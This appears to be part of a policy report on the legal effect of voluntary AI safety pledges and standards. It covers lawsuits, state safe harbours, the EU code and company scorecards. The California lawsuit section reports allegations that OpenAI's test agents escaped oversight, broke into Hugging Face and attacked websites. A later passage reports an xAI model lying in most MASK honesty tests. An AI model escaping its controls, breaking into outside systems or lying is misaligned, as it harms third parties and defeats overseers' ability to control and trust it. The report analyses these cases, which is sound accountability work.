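A public pledge is usually not a contract, because the public gives nothing in return for it, but a company can still break American law if its pledge misleads consumers or investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. States have similar laws, and securities law covers false statements that would matter to investors.

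The fraud case against the software company SolarWinds shows how this can apply to a voluntary standard. In a security statement on its website, SolarWinds said, among other things, that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company in 2023, after Russian hackers had used its software to break into government agencies. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the claim over the security statement continue, mainly because of what SolarWinds had said in it about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds was liable.

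The FTC has also acted over AI, accusing IntelliVision in December 2024 of falsely claiming that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The company settled. A promise about how a company will test future models is harder to litigate than a claim about how a product performs, because the company can say that it described an intention and later changed its mind.

State attorneys general have sued over AI safety claims, but no court is known to have held a developer liable for breaking a safety pledge. Florida was the first state to sue, filing against OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal warnings. In September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models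 without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If granted, the injunction would make outside review compulsory for OpenAI before any legislature had required it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit comes closer to testing whether a developer must keep its safety promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, over the Hugging Face breach. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards for the tests, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies.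 Those policies included the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that the framework called for.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a win for the state on that claim alone would do little to show whether pledges are enforceable.

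According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This helps the state argue that the attack was foreseeable, but to prove that OpenAI misled anyone, the state has to identify statements that were likely to deceive the public. OpenAI could reply that its framework ties safeguards to a model's assessed capabilities, and that it had honestly underestimated this model. That reply would be stronger against the charge of deception than against the charge that its testing was dangerous.

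The state is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted misleading communications or the people who received them, the total could be enormous. In a California case over pelvic mesh, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million, at only $1,250 per violation, because the court counted marketing materials.

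The injunction may matter more than the money, because OpenAI can end its own precautions at any time. According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, then ended the pause on 1 October.

OpenAI says that the suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026) and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other developers' agents also broke into outside systems, which may show that the problem is hard to solve. But as *The T.J. Hooper* illustrates, a court need not excuse a practice because it is common. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported, and a settlement could leave the main question unanswered.

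A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI over the same breach on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer-crime law and seeks court orders but no damages. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face three days later. It also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, under which an AI's autonomy is no defence. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Bot Mutiny reported. LASST must first show that it was itself injured, and it cites dozens of staff hours spent briefing others about the breach. A court may not accept this as an injury, but the attorney general does not need to show one.

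### Safe harbours in Ohio, Colorado and Texas

A legislature can reward companies for following a standard by making it a safe harbour, which protects them wholly or partly from liability. American safe harbours are usually affirmative defences, so the company has to prove it qualifies. Such a law increases l, the saving in expected liability, in the decision rule for adopting a standard.

Ohio passed an early law of this kind for cybersecurity in 2018. It gives a business a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach, if the business had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its SP 800-53 catalogue and the ISO 27000 series. When one of these documents changes, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. The defence covers only private tort claims over stolen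 personal or restricted information. An AI company could use it if thieves copied its customers' chat logs, but not if its chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further. It would have required organisations using high-risk AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. Organisations that followed such a framework would also have had a defence against enforcement by the state attorney general if they found and cured a violation themselves. The act never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

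The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the start date. The working group behind the revision had already removed references to outside standards from its draft, Fryc writes. Companies that had adopted the AI RMF to prepare for the old act therefore lost the main legal benefit of doing so, though they may still be able to use their records in a negligence case.

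The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Its safe harbour protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This is narrower than Fryc's summary, which describes a defence for companies that comply with the AI RMF. A company that discovers the violation through red-teaming gets the same protection without following any framework, so companies have less reason to adopt one.

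The Texan law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST rewrites the profile, the defence changes too, without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law current, but it gives a federal agency, and any White House that directs its revisions, some influence over who is liable in Texas.

| Law | Status | What following a standard gains a company |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | In force | A defence against tort claims over data breaches |
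| Colorado, 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | A defence against the attorney general, if the company cured the violation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless delayed | No duty of care to defend against; the draft revision dropped outside standards |
| Texas, 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A defence against the attorney general, if an internal review found the violation |

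Legislators in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont have proposed broader safe harbours that would protect AI companies from product-liability lawsuits. Developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry practice and give the state attorney general a data sheet with their red-teaming results. Companies that deploy AI but don't develop it would need only a risk management framework based on outside standards. The developers' terms are better for the public because the state at least gets evidence. If a deployer's framework is loose, a careless company could qualify by producing the paperwork, and people injured by its AI would lose a claim.

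### State laws that enforce a developer's own policy

Under deception law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that says it "aims to" monitor its tests is harder to sue than one that says it will. California tried to address this problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

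The framework must explain how the developer defines and tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using models internally. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. SB 53 does not name the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, or require a developer to adopt either. But the developer has to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, and may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

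SB 53 makes a developer's own policy legally binding, so a developer can no longer lawfully leave a strict policy on its website while quietly following a weaker one. The developer still chooses how strict the policy is, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it published the change and its reasons. A developer that did the same today would probably meet this part of SB 53.

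That is close to what California accuses OpenAI of doing. The cover page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it. No developer can currently be sure what it means to "comply with" a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate", so a ruling on that question would be useful to all of them.

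New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks, explain how they handle outside standards and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Montana's narrower law covers AI that controls critical infrastructure and requires organisations that deploy it to have a risk management policy that takes outside standards into account.

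### The EU code and the presumption of conformity

EU law gives some standards a stronger effect. When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it receive a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those. Suppose the law requires a high-risk AI system to keep adequate logs, and a cited standard lists the events to record. A company that records those events does not have to argue about what "adequate" means, while a company that uses a different method has to show that its method satisfies the law. Authorities can still act against a system that turns out to be dangerous, even if it meets the standard.

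The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a stopgap until European standards for such models exist, and it does not create this presumption. The duties it covers are compulsory and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires a company framework much like those developers already publish.

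The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

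Signing changes how a company proves compliance and how the Commission supervises it. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Any fine is still for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the code but complies with the Act in another way has not broken the law.

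These differences became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. Smaller developers therefore risk a larger share of their turnover if they choose a method that the Commission rejects.

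### Are these standards voluntary in name only?

Some critics think a voluntary standard with legal consequences is compulsory in practice. Fryc concludes that frameworks such as the AI RMF are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that a voluntary programme tends to become a standard of care when most of an industry joins it, and that companies which stay out may face informal pressure.

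David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, reportedly made a similar objection in May 2026 to the planned executive order on reviewing models before release. Earlier that week he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan, but he telephoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing, according to Lawfare. He reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime, slow American developers and help China. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the review mandatory, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony.

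Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the shorter 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quoted him defending the shorter window as a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. So his complaint was partly about delay, which the shorter window addressed. His fear about later governments is harder to address, because a future president could replace the order, along with its disclaimer of mandatory licensing, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless.

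Defenders of optional standards can cite Meta, which refused to sign the EU code and kept the right to sell its models in Europe, provided that it meets the Act's duties in its own way. Texas does not punish a company for ignoring NIST's framework, although the company may lose a defence. In a negligence case, a company can argue that its own precautions were at least as good as the standard's. An optional standard also gives companies that don't want to defend their own methods one that is likely to be accepted. If legislators removed the standards but kept the duties, companies would be less certain how to comply, without gaining any freedom.

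This defence works best for companies that can afford to develop an alternative. Meta can pay engineers and lawyers to design one and explain it to the Commission, while a company with 20 employees will probably copy the code or the standard. A standard that is cheap to read and follow is likely to matter more to a small company than a theoretical right to devise its own method. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that officially cited standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in free access to them.

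The American pre-release review gives companies less choice than the EU code, even though the code has a binding law behind it. A developer that rejects the code can read the Act and work out another way to comply, but one that declines the review cannot design an alternative because the benchmarks and framework are secret. It also risks measures like the export controls on Anthropic's models. Sacks was right that a voluntary review could work like a licence. Publishing the terms and promising in writing not to penalise developers for declining would do more to keep the review voluntary than shortening it did.

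## Measuring whether AI companies keep their commitments

Outsiders can seldom look inside an AI company to check whether it kept its commitments, so researchers mostly compare the commitments with what companies publish. The most detailed comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023. It covered the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The average score was 53%.

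### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House never specified what a company had to do to satisfy each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. For the commitment on model weights, the three indicators were whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 judgements.

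The researchers used only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as model reports, policies and blog posts, and excluded leaks and news stories. They searched by hand first and then with an AI search tool. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team discussed the other 117 and agreed on final scores.

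OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, which is 83%.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies | Why OpenAI lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% | None lost |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 53% | None lost |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 23% | No evidence of an insider-threat programme |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% | None lost |
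| Labelling AI images and sound | 4 of 4 | 92% | None lost |
| Public reports on models | 5 of 7 | 64% | No full account of the model's limits or of its appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% | No evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Help with society's challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% | No qualifying programme to help citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 | 53% | |

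Some of these judgements are debatable. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund to educate voters and vulnerable communities about AI. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. Anthropic came second with 24 points, and one more would have tied it with OpenAI.

The scoring also gives more weight to commitments with more indicators, so public reports count more than twice as much as the security of model weights. If all eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would score 85%, the average would fall to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

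### High and low scores

OpenAI and Anthropic scored 80%, followed by Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple was last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

The headline average for protecting model weights is 17%, with 11 companies, including Palantir, scoring zero. The researchers' detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. This raises the average to the 23% shown above. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme for its models.

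All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' criteria. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. These two gaps largely overlap, since all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies behave better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices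 already fitted the commitments more closely.

### What the score leaves out

Only the commitment on public reports required companies to disclose anything publicly, so a company may protect its model weights very well, keep the details secret for good reason and still score zero. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights using public documents, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

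The score can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the information-sharing commitment, but the researchers required more than public disclosure.

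Some commitments did not apply to the companies that made them. Eight of the 16 companies had no models that produce images or sound, yet each received all four points for labelling such content. Excluding those 32 points and Palantir's three default points would lower the average only slightly, from about 53% to (256 − 35) / (480 − 35), or about 50%. But the 92% score for labelling is a poor measure of how well companies label AI content.

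A larger gap is that nobody scored the companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories had met 40% of the indicators before the pledges and 53% afterwards, while comparable non-signatories went from 30% to 43%. Both groups would have improved by 13 points, so the pledges would probably have added nothing. We cannot tell from the 53% alone whether the commitments changed what companies did.

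### Seoul frameworks on time, late and missing

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline, February 2025, for publishing a safety framework. After the deadline, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found that six of the 16 original signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and found every company's risk thresholds vague.

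By mid-March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Six others had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR still counted 12 in December, so the companies that were a month late in March had not caught up. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

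Counting documents can make a company's record look better than it is. METR's list included a draft from xAI that consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.

The quality of the published frameworks also varies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by copying existing practices. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

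Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies' frameworks promise but did not check whether the companies keep those promises. Their results still help explain why checking is hard. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition that an outsider could use to show that a company had exceeded its limit.

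### Disputes over a company's own rules

xAI's August 2025 framework included a rule that was unusually easy to check. It barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That complied with the rule, but a model that lies in almost half of the tests is not reassuring, and a company that knows the exact limit can train a model to score just below it.

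In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the text clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

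### Late and missing safety reports

The White House and Seoul pledges both cover public reporting on new models. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report, and it still had not published one when Fortune (2025) covered the omission on 9 April. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests and did not answer questions about whether a report existed, according to Fortune (2025). xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

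Neither pledge specifies how many days a company has to publish its report, so a late report may not strictly break the pledge. But people start relying on a model as soon as it is released, and a report published weeks later comes too late to help them decide whether to rely on it.

Disputes in 2026 were more often about what counts as a new model. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a safety report, called a system card, and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro without one of its own. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. The post also says that, as far as its writers knew, OpenAI had run no safety tests on GPT-5.4 Pro, though outsiders cannot rule out unpublished tests.

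Google faced a similar complaint about its 12 February update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

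Companies could avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on a rule in advance, such as requiring a new report for any product that scores a set amount higher than its predecessor. There seems to be no complete count of how many major releases had a report on the day they came out. Journalists and watchdogs have found good evidence that companies miss reports, but because they look for failures, their cases are a poor guide to how often this happens.

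### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, using fixed scales but deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

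| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Framework promised in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not published |

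The letter grades make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the index lists its grade as a C+. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above D+ in that area in the table of grades. Reviewers criticised four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause. Of the six companies based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported on how they follow the Hiroshima code, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

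Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, even though businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair criticism of some of the benchmarks, since the developer does not control the finished product. But it is a weak excuse for not having the safety framework Mistral promised in Seoul, since Meta has also released open-weight models and did publish a framework.

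Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The choice of indicators adds to this problem. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could keep all its promises and still reject such a ban. The institute publishes its evidence, so sceptical readers can ignore these indicators and check the rest. However, it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

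### Where the assessments agree

| Assessment | Standard used | Companies | Highest result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments | 16 | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Practice in other high-risk industries | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' judgement on fixed grading scales | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

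Anthropic comes first or second in all four assessments, and companies differ widely in each. Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top, using different evidence and scoring methods. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be just an accident of one team's method. But the assessments are not fully independent, because the institute borrowed its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the Stelling study. All four also reward companies that publish a lot.

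Companies' scores vary much more across studies than their rankings do, mainly because the studies use different standards. Anthropic scored 80% against its commitments to the White House and 34% against what Stelling and colleagues would expect of a high-risk industry. Both scores can be accurate, because a company can keep most of its promises if they are undemanding and still fall short of a stricter standard.

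All these assessments have weak evidence about what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them, and it does not grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little. It stopped collecting evidence two months before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters. Company reports also depend on the company's own tests. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but an outsider could not have checked this from the published report alone.

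### Testing the 2026 accord

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments. Each commitment should set a specific goal and describe the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It should target particular companies or one role in the supply chain, so that companies without model weights do not promise to protect them. The public should also be able to verify it, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images that partly follows this advice by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

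The September 2026 accord, together with the deadlines agreed in December, does better on the first two recommendations than the 2023 commitments did.

| Recommendation | What the accord and its deadlines do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Set dates and four layers of control, but do not define an adequate control, audit or auditor | Partly met |
| Targeted | Cover companies that train and deploy frontier models, but give all six the same duties | Mostly met |
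| Publicly verifiable | Require a published plan for technical controls, but let audits and board reports stay private | Mostly not met |

The duties make sense for Nvidia as a model developer, but the main problem with their targeting is that they do not cover its more important role as the supplier of chips to the other signatories.

Trump published the accord on the day it was signed, so outsiders can read the promises (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Checking whether companies keep them will be harder. Researchers could turn the December agreement into five yes-or-no indicators for each company, but only the plan for technical controls has to be public. A company that did everything it agreed to but published only what it had to would therefore score one out of five.

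## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Unlike the studies of AI pledges, some research on older industries compares members of a voluntary programme with similar companies that stayed out. The results are mixed. Members of a chemical industry programme cut their pollution no faster than non-members, but factories certified to an environmental standard spent less time violating air-pollution rules. Two cybersecurity standards are backed by stronger incentives, but there is less evidence of what they achieved.

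### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made every member adopt it.

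The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for this.

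The best-known evaluation, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned roughly a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

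Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were large or had well-known names. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after the programme began, but members improved no faster than they had before.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to make members improve faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them improve more slowly.

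### Selection bias

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that distort a comparison between them, a problem called selection bias. Suppose that 100 modern plants can cut pollution by 8% a year, 100 old plants can manage only 2%, and a programme has no effect on either. If 20 modern plants and 60 old ones join, members cut pollution by an average of (20 × 8 + 60 × 2) / 80 = 3.5%. The plants that stay out average (80 × 8 + 40 × 2) / 120 = 6%, so the programme appears to do harm. If modern plants were more likely to join than old ones, it would appear to work.

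Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from other differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. One came from the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change what Dow releases in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow then also used the cleaner technology from New Jersey in Louisiana.

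The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to almost four years of that decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper, also called *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* but covering fewer plants, found in a simple comparison that members polluted about 20% more per employee than non-members. Correcting for selection reduced the gap to 3–5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published paper put the gap at 15.1%. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

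### Why poor performers join

A heavily polluting company may join a programme like Responsible Care because it has the most to learn from the other members. It also has the most to hide, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies make the same public statements. Without the code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

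Companies can use membership to hide poor performance only while outsiders cannot easily see how they perform. Doing so also weakens the benefits of membership that attract careful companies. But King and Lenox could not observe managers' motives, and they found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

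Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because explosions, unlike routine emissions, destroy company equipment and make the news.

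The industry's reputation also benefited. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. This helps the companies, but it can hurt the public if the programme eases pressure on companies without reducing their pollution.

### Compulsory certification from 2005

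The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, later reformed the programme. It introduced outside certification of members' headquarters and plants and began to publish performance data for individual companies, according to Quality Digest. Certification became compulsory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who wrote the 2000 study with Lenox, credited the industry with responding constructively to their criticism. He thought the changes seemed to be working, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

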